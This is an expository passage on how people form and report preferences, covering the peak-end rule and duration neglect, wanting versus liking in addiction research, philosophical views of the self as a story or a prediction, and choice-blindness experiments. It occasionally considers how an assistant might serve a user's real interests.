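Suppose a pain stays at 8 for 60 seconds and then stops. The total pain is 8 × 60 = 480, and the peak-end score is 8, because the worst and last moments are both 8. Now add 30 seconds in which the pain fades steadily from 8 to 6. These seconds average 7, so they add 210, for a total of 690. The worst moment is still 8 but the last is now 6, so the peak-end score falls to 7. The longer episode contains 44% more pain, yet the peak-end rule predicts that people will remember it as less bad.

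### Cold water and colonoscopies

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested this prediction on 32 male students. Each student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, though it was still unpleasantly cold. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 people in a later, modified version of the experiment.

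The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, so the result doesn't depend on how the ratings are added up. Most students wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. On average they judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but these judgments had little to do with their choice. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell towards the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly, as the peak-end rule predicts.

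Kahneman and colleagues called the choice a mistake. They doubted that anyone would have kept his hand in the warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. But bad memory can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier study, Carol Varey and Kahneman showed people records of somebody else's discomfort, rated every five minutes. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the final 4 only added five more minutes of discomfort and they had no experience of their own to recall.

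Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found a similar pattern in patients having a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how bad patients later judged them to be. The worst and final moments predicted those judgements well.

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then tried to improve patients' memories of the procedure by making its ending gentler. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients to the usual procedure or to one in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it.

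| | Usual procedure | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Patients who returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The difference in memory was small but probably real. The return rates could easily have differed by chance, since the difference became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for patients' previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what the doctors found. The trial is also a poor example of people preferring more pain. Multiplying average pain by length gives about 99 for the usual procedure and 97 for the gentler one, so patients who had the gentler one probably suffered no more in total.

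Better evidence on return rates may come from cervical screening. Yen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ran a trial with 266 women, some of whom had a painless step added at the end of the test. According to the clinical trial listing site WhichTrial, a larger study started in March 2026 and will examine whether the extra step affects participation in screening.

### How well the peak-end rule holds

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's overall judgement of it. Duration had almost no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted their judgements about as well as the peak and end did. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain was the best single predictor of remembered discomfort, with a correlation of 0.56, against 0.44 for the worst moment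 and 0.33 for the last three minutes.

The cold-water experiment fits both explanations. In the example with 60 and 90 seconds of pain, the extra half minute lowers the average from 8 to 7.7, so someone who remembered the average perfectly would also prefer the longer episode. Some evidence suggests that the peak and end matter apart from their effect on the average. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of people doing a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much discomfort people remembered, while the total did not. Still, the evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

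The peak and end seem to add less in daily life. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) asked 1,889 people in Germany and Poland several times a day for four weeks how happy they felt. People's average ratings explained 46% of the variation in how happy they later said they were in general. Adding each person's happiest and last moments raised this only to 48%.

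Scharbert and colleagues also asked 374 of the participants to estimate their own average rating. The happiest and last moments had no detectable effect on these estimates, although the happiest day and the happiest week still did. So people can partly correct for the peak-end rule when asked for an average, but these participants still overestimated how happy they had been.

Some researchers have found no peak-end effect. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments on small pleasures such as gifts, with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The rule predicts that people will be less satisfied with a very good gift followed by a lesser one than with the very good gift alone. This did not happen in any age group.

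The peak-end rule also seems to weaken with time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the peak and end predicted people's judgements less well after somewhere between three and seven weeks, when people relied more on general knowledge about such events. It also cites a day reconstruction study in three national samples, in which people largely ignored how a day had ended when they judged it. The average of the day's episodes, weighted by length, best predicted their judgements. The woman's opinion at breakfast is recent enough for the rule to apply, but it concerns an ordinary hour, for which the evidence is weaker.

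### Kahneman's change of view

Kahneman first thought that experience was the reality and that people's judgements about their lives were merely biased reports of it. If so, anyone acting for a person should try to improve her experience from moment to moment, whatever she says about it later.

Research on daily life made Daniel Kahneman doubt that well-being should be judged by experience. People's incomes predicted how satisfied they were with their lives much better than how happy they felt from day today. Daily happiness depended mainly on whether they were with people they liked, yet they did not arrange their lives to spend as much time as possible with friends. In an interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2018), Kahneman said he had left the field partly because he had wanted to maximise experience, while people wanted to be satisfied with themselves and their lives. He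 also observed that memories are all people get to keep.

Kahneman did not adopt life satisfaction as the right measure either, and in 2022 he said he was baffled. He thought satisfaction depends mostly on comparisons, according to Quartz's *Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy*. That would make satisfaction an awkward basis for welfare, since a person could become more satisfied simply because her neighbours were doing worse.

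The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan raised another objection with Kahneman, that people often predict their future feelings badly and so may set themselves goals that aren't good for them. Dolan had also asked a few hundred students in London to choose between day-to-day happiness and satisfaction with their lives, and 40% chose happiness. Kahneman's claim about what people want therefore holds for at most 60% of these students.

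In 2012, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues published a larger test of whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest. They gave about 2,700 Americans pairs of hypothetical options, such as a job paying $80,000 that allows seven and a half hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that allows six. People said which option would make them happier and which they would choose. The two answers agreed about 83% of the time. Where they differed, people's choices also reflected their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and the happiness of their families. People didn't have to live with their choices, and they may have given matching answers to seem consistent. Still, the exceptions are hard to explain if expected happiness is all people want.

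### Errors of memory and values that survive correction

A person's later judgement of an experience may differ from the sum of its moments because she made an error, or because she cares about something besides how the moments felt. One way to find out which is to give her the facts and ask again. A student who chose the long cold-water trial could look at the record from his dial. If he then switches to the short trial, his first choice was an error. If he still chooses the long one because he likes unpleasant things to end gently, he is expressing a value, though it seems an odd thing to value in half a minute of cold water.

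The same value is much less odd when applied to a whole life. The philosopher David Velleman compares a life that starts badly and improves with one that starts well and declines. Most people think the first life is better, even if both contain the same total of good and bad moments. Their preference is not a memory error, because they know what both lives contain.

But not every judgement about the shape of a life deserves this respect. Ed Diener and colleagues found in 2001 that people rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly more highly than the same life with some additional, mildly pleasant years. Someone who held this view would probably still take those years if she were offered them. Her rating would then look like another case of duration neglect, made despite having all the facts. The correction therefore has to include asking her directly whether she would want the extra time.

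Someone who cares only about experience can also have reason to prefer a better memory. In the worked example, the longer episode adds 210 units of pain. If the gentler memory later spares the person one unit of dread per second for three and a half minutes, her total suffering is the same. Kahneman and colleagues did not think their students had calculated this way, but a patient who is frightened of her next colonoscopy might.

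Her doctor would then have to decide whether to ask her. Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to remember a procedure more favorably, while most patients who had tried both procedures would choose the longer one. They left open which preference should have authority. Armitage (2025) argues in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* that doctors who extend a procedure without explaining why deny patients an informed decision. Nobody knows whether the effect would persist if patients were told the reason. But a patient who hears the reason and agrees because she wants to dread the next examination less is not making a mistake that her doctor needs to correct.

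The assistant could do something similar with the feed. Suppose the woman had rated her enjoyment every ten minutes, and the scores were high until the last one, which she gave after reading an upsetting post. If seeing the scores at breakfast changes her mind about the hour, the ending had distorted her judgement. If she agrees that she enjoyed the hour but says she had meant to spend the evening writing to her sister, more data about her enjoyment won't settle the matter. Researchers who compare AI users' immediate ratings with their later regret have to make the same distinction.

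### Whether there are two preference-holders

The experiencing self has a strong claim to matter in its own right, because it is the one in pain. But it does poorly on the other tests of a self. It makes no plans and has no goals that outlast the moment. It knows things the remembering self may forget, such as how bad the fortieth second was, but it can't use them later. In Kahneman's account, the remembering self makes all the choices, sometimes based on a false memory. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman wrote that he identified with his remembering self and that the experiencing self was like a stranger to him.

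This division of labour is too neat. A student with his hand in cold water would surely take the towel if someone offered it, and he would be choosing while in pain. Looking back is also an experience. The woman's regret at breakfast is unpleasant while it lasts, so it belongs in the sum of her moments along with the pleasure of scrolling.

We can explain all these results by assuming a single person who feels, remembers imperfectly and cares about more than her feelings. She has one interest in not being in pain, and she can be wrong about how much pain she felt. When the student learns that the long trial hurt more and changes his choice, he does not have to overrule another self.

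## Wanting without liking: brain studies and addiction

The students who chose the longer cold-water trial remembered it as less unpleasant, so seeing their own ratings might have changed their minds. But some people keep taking a drug they no longer expect to enjoy, even though they know what it is doing to them. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that this can happen because the brain produces the urge for a reward and the pleasure it gives in different ways, so the urge can grow while the pleasure stays the same.

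In this research, "wanting" means the pull toward something and "liking" means the pleasure it gives. The quotation marks show that a person need not be conscious of either. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that "wanting" differs from an ordinary desire, which has a goal the person could state. "Wanting" depends more on cues, such as the smell of bread or the sight of a familiar pub. Berridge and Aldridge classify it as a kind of decision utility, the weight an outcome carries when someone chooses. On their view, a craving can raise the decision utility of a drink without making the drink any nicer to have or to remember.

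### Measuring pleasure and pull

Babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Rats do too, sticking out their tongues at sugar and gaping at bitter quinine. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used these reactions to measure liking. Experimenters run the liquid straight into a rat's mouth, so even a rat that never looks for food can show whether it likes the taste. They measure wanting by what a rat does to get a reward, such as how hard it works or how readily it approaches.

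Berridge and Robinson tested the belief, held by many scientists, that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. They used a toxin to destroy dopamine fibres in rats, some of which lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in two areas important for reward. Rats with such damage starve even with food in front of them unless someone feeds them, but these rats reacted to sugar and quinine as usual. They also learned to dislike a sweet taste after associating it with illness, which a mere reflex could not explain.

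Extra dopamine increases wanting. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their nerve cells by 70%. These mice set off down a runway towards a sweet reward sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and were harder to distract. When they tasted sugar, they showed no more signs of liking it than ordinary mice did.

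Pleasure seems to depend on much smaller brain areas than desire does. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that injecting an opioid into a site of about one cubic millimetre tripled rats' liking reactions to sugar. Injections elsewhere in the same region did not increase liking, but they made the rats eat at least twice as much. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

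Researchers disagree about how dopamine affects choices. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, changing an animal's dopamine does not alter which of two foods it picks when neither takes work to get. If the tastier food takes work, an animal with more dopamine works harder for it. A change in how hard an animal works for a food therefore need not mean that its preferences have changed. Similarly, a smoker who gets off the sofa for a cigarette only on some evenings may still prefer smoking to not smoking on the others.

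### Pursuing what was never pleasant

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Berridge describe teaching 12 rats that a metal lever meant a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. The rats soon turned away whenever the lever appeared. The researchers then gave them injections that made them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found that much salt disgusting. They took almost no interest in another lever that had never predicted anything.

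If we leave out rewards expected later, the researchers' model of a cue's pull is

pull = r + log κ,

where r is the value the animal has learned from experience and κ is how strongly its current state amplifies the cue. In the ordinary state κ is 1, so log κ is 0. A lever with a learned value of −2 then repels the rat. If salt hunger raises κ to 100, the natural logarithm is 4.6 and the pull becomes 2.6, so the rat approaches without having to taste the salt again.

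Most of the rats also showed signs of liking when they saw the lever, so this was not wanting without liking. But their wanting contradicted everything they had learned about how the salt tasted. It also served them well, because they now needed salt and would have avoided it if they had relied on memory.

Berridge's group has also made rats pursue something harmful. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used laser light to stimulate part of the amygdala whenever a rat came near a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. The stimulated rats flinched at each shock but soon returned, and they climbed over a barrier to reach it.

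In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) tested whether these rats put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the stimulation. Stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session, while controls took fewer than two. Eleven of the 35 rats they compared would not work for the laser alone, yet touched the rod almost as often as the others. The rats could also have had the laser without the shock by stopping just short of the rod, but none did. When the researchers switched the laser off, the rats largely avoided the rod. Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have wanted the rod without wanting the shocks, much as a gambler can be drawn to a fruit machine without being drawn to losing.

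### Evidence from people

Human studies fit the distinction, although they rely more on what people report. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Terry Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews studies in which lowering people's dopamine reduced how much they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, enjoy milkshakes as much as people without the disease.

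In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. They may have felt something too faint to report, but their behaviour still showed a preference they sincerely denied having.

Medication for Parkinson's disease provides more striking evidence. Without medication, patients are less likely than other people to have addictions. Up to 45% of patients on drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating. Some patients also take far more of another dopamine medication, L-dopa, than their doctors prescribed, and visit several neurologists to get it, but they do not necessarily like it more than other patients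 do. These cases suggest that a change in dopamine can create a want the person had no earlier reason to have. But the origin of a want does not determine whether it is worth satisfying. An antidepressant, for example, may restore someone's wish to see her friends.

Semaglutide and similar drugs, which imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 and treat diabetes and obesity, may reduce the desire for alcohol. In a survey described in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026), nearly half of the drinkers who started such a drug said they had cut back within three months. But the survey had no comparison group, and people who are trying to lose weight have other reasons to drink less.

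Results from randomised trials are more mixed. In 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues found that semaglutide reduced weekly craving in a trial with 48 participants. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a later trial in which people seeking treatment drank about as often on semaglutide as on a placebo, but had fewer days of heavy drinking. The drug did not eliminate their cravings in the laboratory. If it worked mainly by weakening the effect of cues, we would expect people to start drinking on fewer occasions. The result fits at least as well with people enjoying later drinks less, or feeling full or sick sooner. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure how strongly a drink attracts people before the first sip and how much they enjoy it afterwards.

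### Incentive sensitisation

Terry Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on the distinction between wanting and liking in 1993. Repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system of some people more reactive, and this sensitisation can last for years. Since dopamine produces wanting rather than liking, the person wants the drug more while the pleasure stays the same or declines. The extra wanting comes in bursts, when the person encounters a cue linked to the drug or vividly imagines taking it, and stress makes it stronger.

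The difference between wanting and liking explains some facts about addiction that withdrawal cannot. People often relapse months after detoxification, when they no longer have withdrawal symptoms, and cocaine can be highly addictive although its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

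The brain evidence in people is less decisive. Some scans show weaker dopamine responses in addicted people, which seems to contradict the theory. Robinson and Berridge answer that a hospital scanner is very different from the places where people take drugs, and that sensitised responses appear mainly in familiar settings. Some evidence supports this, as cocaine users who prepared the drug in their usual way did show stronger responses. But their argument also makes it easy to explain results that go against the theory.

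The theory also doesn't cover everyone who uses drugs. Only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many heavy users stop on their own by their thirties or forties. Robinson and Berridge accept that these people may never have become strongly sensitised.

### Whose preference a relapse expresses

Suppose a man who has been sober for two years walks past his old bar, goes in and gets drunk. On the sensitisation theory, the bar triggered a desire to drink that was out of proportion to any pleasure he expected. Robinson and Berridge say that such a desire "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it", rather than overriding his choice. He still chose the drink, but his choice is poor evidence of what it was worth to him.

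If a drinker relapses out of habit, the relapse need not express any preference. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking as he spoke. Habit explains lapses like this, but it doesn't easily explain how addicted people raise money, find dealers and negotiate, often solving new problems every day. Some habit theorists add that addictive habits carry a special urgency. Robinson and Berridge reply, reasonably, that the urgency then explains the addiction better than the habit does.

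The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts can be rational planners. In their theory, past use lowers a person's well-being but makes further use more attractive compared with abstaining, and the person foresees both effects. Suppose the man values a year like this:

| | Drinks this year | Stays sober this year |
|---|---|---|
| Was sober last year | 10 | 8 |
| Drank last year | 5 | 2 |

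If he starts drinking and never stops, he gets 10 in the first year and 5 in every later year. If he never starts, he gets 8 every year. With a yearly discount factor δ of 0.3, drinking is worth 12.1 in total and sobriety 11.4, so he starts. He then keeps drinking, because stopping would mean a year worth only 2. With δ = 0.6, drinking is worth 17.5 and sobriety 20, so he never starts.

On this theory the man has one consistent set of preferences, and a relapse after two years means that his circumstances have changed, perhaps through a divorce. Only harm to others would justify interfering. Smokers seem to look ahead, since they cut down when they learn that a tax will rise. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi pointed out in 2001 that smokers with present bias would also do this. Treating the bias as a mistake, they calculated that the best cigarette tax would be at least a dollar a pack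 higher than Becker and Murphy's theory implies. So the same behaviour can be used to support different policies, depending on which of the smoker's preferences count.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2004) drew on Robinson and Berridge's research to argue that some drug use is a mistake. In their model, cues can trigger a reckless "hot" state like the one Embrey describes. When calm, an addicted person knows this and can plan around it. Suppose his usual way home carries a 20% risk of such an episode and a detour carries a 2% risk. If he counts a relapse as a loss of 50, the detour reduces his average loss from 10 to 1, so he should take it if he counts the extra walk as a loss of less than 9.

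Bernheim and Rangel count only the calm preferences. They therefore favour policies that remove cues or help people avoid them, which do little harm to anyone who wants the drug even when calm. An assistant could similarly help the woman with the feed by muting the feed's notifications in the evening, while leaving her free to open it. The model's weakness is that real cravings rarely make people indifferent to consequences. For example, clinics have persuaded many cocaine users to abstain by giving them vouchers for clean urine tests.

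The psychologist Gene Heyman cites such results as evidence that addiction is a disorder of choice. He also points to American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam, of whom only about 12% became addicted again within three years of coming home. In his account, people who choose one drink at a time may find each drink better than going without, yet prefer a sober life to a drinking one. On this view, the man in the bar has both preferences, and he got drunk because he was thinking only about that evening. Ainslie's account in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* is similar, except that the man has also stopped trusting his own resolutions.

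Robinson and Berridge agree that people can resist cravings, but they doubt that many people can resist every time. If the man has a 99% chance of resisting each craving, independently of the others, he has only a 37% chance of resisting all of 100 cravings. So although the voucher studies show that he can refuse a drink, they don't show that he can easily stay sober.

The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that people often use drugs for a purpose, such as relieving distress or loneliness. If the man drinks because he can't bear his evenings alone, his relapse expresses an ordinary preference among bad options. Locking up the alcohol would leave him lonely, so anyone acting for him should first try to improve his options. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people drink or take drugs to relieve distress. Pickard's account explains less well why people relapse when they have good alternatives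 and expect little relief.

### Whether a pull is a preference

This kind of wanting can occur independently of pleasure, belief and plans, but a lack of pleasure does not rule it out as a preference. People reasonably want many things that will give them no pleasure. A woman may want her children to do well after her death, or want to know a diagnosis that will make her miserable. Nor does a lack of pleasure distinguish addiction from other wants, since the drinkers in the ten-year study still liked alcohol.

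Wanting is more suspect when it doesn't respond to what the person believes. If the woman waiting for her diagnosis learns that the envelope on the table is her neighbour's, she no longer has any reason to open it. The cocaine users, by contrast, kept pressing a button that they believed was worthless. But cravings do respond to some beliefs. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, but start to crave them as landing approaches.

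Conflict with a plan is weaker evidence. Someone who gets up to dance when a song comes on may be glad she did, even though she hadn't planned to. A plan can also be out of date, as the rats' avoidance of salt would have been if it had continued.

Economists infer preferences from choices, so they would count a pull that changes a person's choices as changing her preferences. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that the strength of a pull is a poor measure of how much its object matters to her. A pull deserves the least weight when it persists after she has learned what she will get and she can find nothing good in getting it. She may also wish she did not have the desire, like the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

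The part of the brain that produces the craving probably has no preferences of its own. Warlow and colleagues also let rats choose between sugar and cocaine, with the laser accompanying one of them. The rats chose the reward that came with the laser 87% of the time, whether it was sugar or cocaine, while control rats chose the two about equally. If this part of the brain had its own goals, what the rats pursued probably wouldn't depend so heavily on which reward came with the laser. So if the man walks past the bar, he isn't depriving a second self of a drink. But he may spend a miserable hour craving one, and his misery is a reason to help him get rid of the craving.

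## Experiments on whether the self is a story or a prediction

The brain process behind a craving probably has no preferences of its own. Some philosophers say something similar about the whole person. They think a human being has habits, feelings and urges, but no inner owner whose wants we could discover. To them, the self is either a story people tell about themselves or a model the brain uses to make predictions.

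### The self as a story

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compared the self to a chair's centre of gravity, which has a location but no mass or colour. Nobody will find it by taking the chair apart, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett thought we explain people's behaviour in the same way, by treating each person as having a self, and that it is a mistake to look for this self in the brain. He imagined a robot that prints the autobiography of someone called Gilbert. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the next chapter describes somebody like you hitting Gilbert. The robot isn't conscious and has no Gilbert inside it, but anyone trying to understand the robot will find it convenient to talk about him.

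Stories also leave things out. Nothing in Conan Doyle's books settles whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, so there is no fact about it. A novelist who answers such a question in a sequel makes up the answer. Dennett thinks people fill in their own characters in the same way. If he is right, a woman who says she would rather live by the sea may be inventing that preference as she states it.

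This doesn't make the self an illusion. Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, called it an abstraction, like dollars or the Equator. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, likes the comparison but thinks the self should be the centre of a person's psychology rather than of their story. On Sebo's view, a person could have steady wants even if everything she said about them was wrong.

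In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), the philosopher Marya Schechtman argued that people make themselves the persons they are by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. Much of the story can stay unspoken, but a person must be able to explain parts of it when asked. The story must also fit the basic facts, so a man who sincerely tells Napoleon's life as his own does not become Napoleon.

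Galen Strawson replied in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that not everyone experiences life as a story. He doesn't, and he does not feel that his present self existed in his distant past. His evidence is largely his own testimony, but if it is accurate, one exception is enough to refute a claim about everyone. Strawson presumably has preferences too, so people don't need a life story to have them. Schechtman could answer that Strawson has an implicit story, but she claims less the more implicit she allows a story to be.

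### The self as a prediction

According to a theory called predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect next and corrects itself when it is wrong. The philosophers Jakob Hohwy and John Michael apply this to the self. If hunger, tired arms and a bad temper tend to come and go together, the brain can predict them better by assuming they have a common cause, and in Hohwy and Michael's view the self is this assumed cause. The neuroscientist Anil Seth emphasizes predictions that help keep the body alive, such as those about heartbeat and temperature, and treats the experience of being a self as a kind of perception.

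Chris Letheby and Philip Gerrans (2017) drew on reports from people who had taken psychedelic drugs and felt their sense of self disappear while their experience continued. They argued that the drugs disrupt the brain's model of the self, and that there was never a self beyond the model. The reports support the first claim better than the second, because people can lose the sense of something that still exists, as someone under local anaesthetic may lose all sense of having an arm.

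Predictive processing also treats a goal as a strongly held expectation. Suppose a woman expects her living room to be at 21 °C, but her senses indicate 17 °C. In a simplified version of the theory, her brain settles on an average of the two, weighted by how reliable it takes each to be. If the expectation has a weight of 1 and the senses a weight of 9, the average is 17.4 °C, and she has learned that the room is cold. If the weights are reversed, the average is 20.6 °C. Her senses still indicate 17 °C, and the gap of 3.6 degrees will close only if she turns on the heating. The same expectation therefore works like a belief when its relative weight is low and like a desire when it is high.

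An obvious objection is that people who wanted only to avoid surprises would sit in a dark, silent room. Defenders answer that people also have strong expectations of food and company, which would soon go unmet in the room. This answers the objection, but it counts hunger as an expectation, so it keeps desire in the theory and only renames it.

If goals are expectations, it is hard to tell from someone's behaviour what she wants and what she merely believes will happen. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, an essay on what AI systems could learn about human values, gives the example of a person whose brain strongly predicts failure and suffering. She may act in ways that bring them about, and an observer might conclude that she wants to fail. A reader of the essay objected that predictive processing doesn't imply that people simply do whatever they have learned to expect, and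 added that standard decision theory already has trouble separating beliefs from desires.

For example, suppose a man doesn't apply for a job because applying would take 2 units of effort. He may value the job at 20 and think he has a 5% chance of getting it, or value it at 1 and be sure he would get it. Either way, his expected benefit from applying is only 1 unit. The employer could find out which is true by promising him the job if he fills in the form. He will then apply only if he values the job at 20. But this works only if he believes the promise. If he goes on expecting to fail whatever anyone tells him, failure seems to count as his goal under the predictive account, even though he would be delighted to be wrong.

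### Reasons that people make up

The best evidence for the story view comes from people who explain their own choices wrongly. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes how experimenters showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to his right. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Although his left hemisphere had no information about the snow, he explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

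In another test, described in *A little history goes a long way*, experimenters showed the command "stand up" only to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood up and said he needed to stretch. Gazzaniga attributed such explanations to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere and thought healthy people have one too.

The first patient was wrong about why he had picked the shovel, but the choice was sensible because shovels go with snow. He did have a reason, though he didn't know it. His brain was also unusual, and findings including those in *Visual integration across fixation* suggest that the hemispheres of such patients are less separate than the classic experiments implied.

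### Choice blindness

People with intact brains also defend choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

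Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned later. They defended the faces they had rejected with as much confidence and detail as the ones they had chosen, and sometimes cited features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. These participants had kept some memory of what they really liked. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund University, reports that shoppers detected no more than a third of swaps when they tasted the wrong jam or smelled the wrong tea.

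But people may notice more than they admit. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), participants chose between colour photographs on a computer and reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. When the researchers revealed the trick afterwards, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Even when participants said nothing, their pupils had widened at swapped photographs, as pupils do when people are surprised. Of the ten people who never reported a swap, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

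Participants could identify only 29% of the face swaps they had not reported. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so many of these people may have lost track of their choice. Trust in the experimenter also matters. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in three experiments that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025).

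### Whether people come to prefer what they defended

If people were only being polite, a swap should not affect what they like later. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) tested this in Singapore in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. Participants noticed 17% of the swaps at the time. They rated all the faces about six minutes after choosing and again about two weeks later. The table shows how far, on average, they rated the face they had really chosen above the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

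| What happened after the choice | Minutes later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Gave no explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Defending the wrong face weakened the original preference but did not reverse it on average, and the effect was gone after two weeks. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found no significant effect of ordinary swaps on later choices, although participants had accepted 77% of the swapped faces. The researchers also made the computer cursor veer towards the wrong position and then showed participants the face they had wanted. Participants rejected that face 59% of the time and became less likely to choose it later. They seem to have worked out what they wanted partly from where the cursor went.

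Even an arbitrary choice can slightly change what a person likes. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people chose blindly between two faces they had rated equally. They then rated the "chosen" face higher than before, while their rating of the other face hardly changed. Because they chose blindly, the choice could not have reflected a liking that the first ratings missed.

Political opinions are a harder test, since people often care about them. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked Swedish voters about issues such as petrol tax shortly before an election, and secretly changed their answers to favour the other side. The voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they were asked to explain, and 92% of voters accepted a total score that put them on the opposing side. Afterwards, 10% had switched sides and 19% had gone from supporting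 one side to being undecided. The researchers' figure of 48% open to switching also includes people who were undecided at the start. When Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar experiment in Argentina, voting intentions did not change. People were also less confident about altered answers than their real ones, even when they had not noticed the change.

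*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports the longest-lasting effect. The researchers moved some of 140 students' answers to the opposite side of a 100-point scale, and the students accepted 52% of these changes. A week later, the students' answers were on the opposite side from their original ones for 41% of the accepted changes and 12% of the answers left alone. But students mostly accepted changes to opinions they held less confidently. If we also count the changes they corrected, about 26% of all altered answers were on the opposite side after a week. The false feedback therefore reversed roughly one in seven altered answers, beyond those that would have reversed anyway.

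Giving reasons made the change larger. A few minutes after the feedback, accepted answers had moved about 17 points further than corrected ones if students had only read them out, and about 26 points further if they had also defended them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result.

### Anchors and the wording of questions

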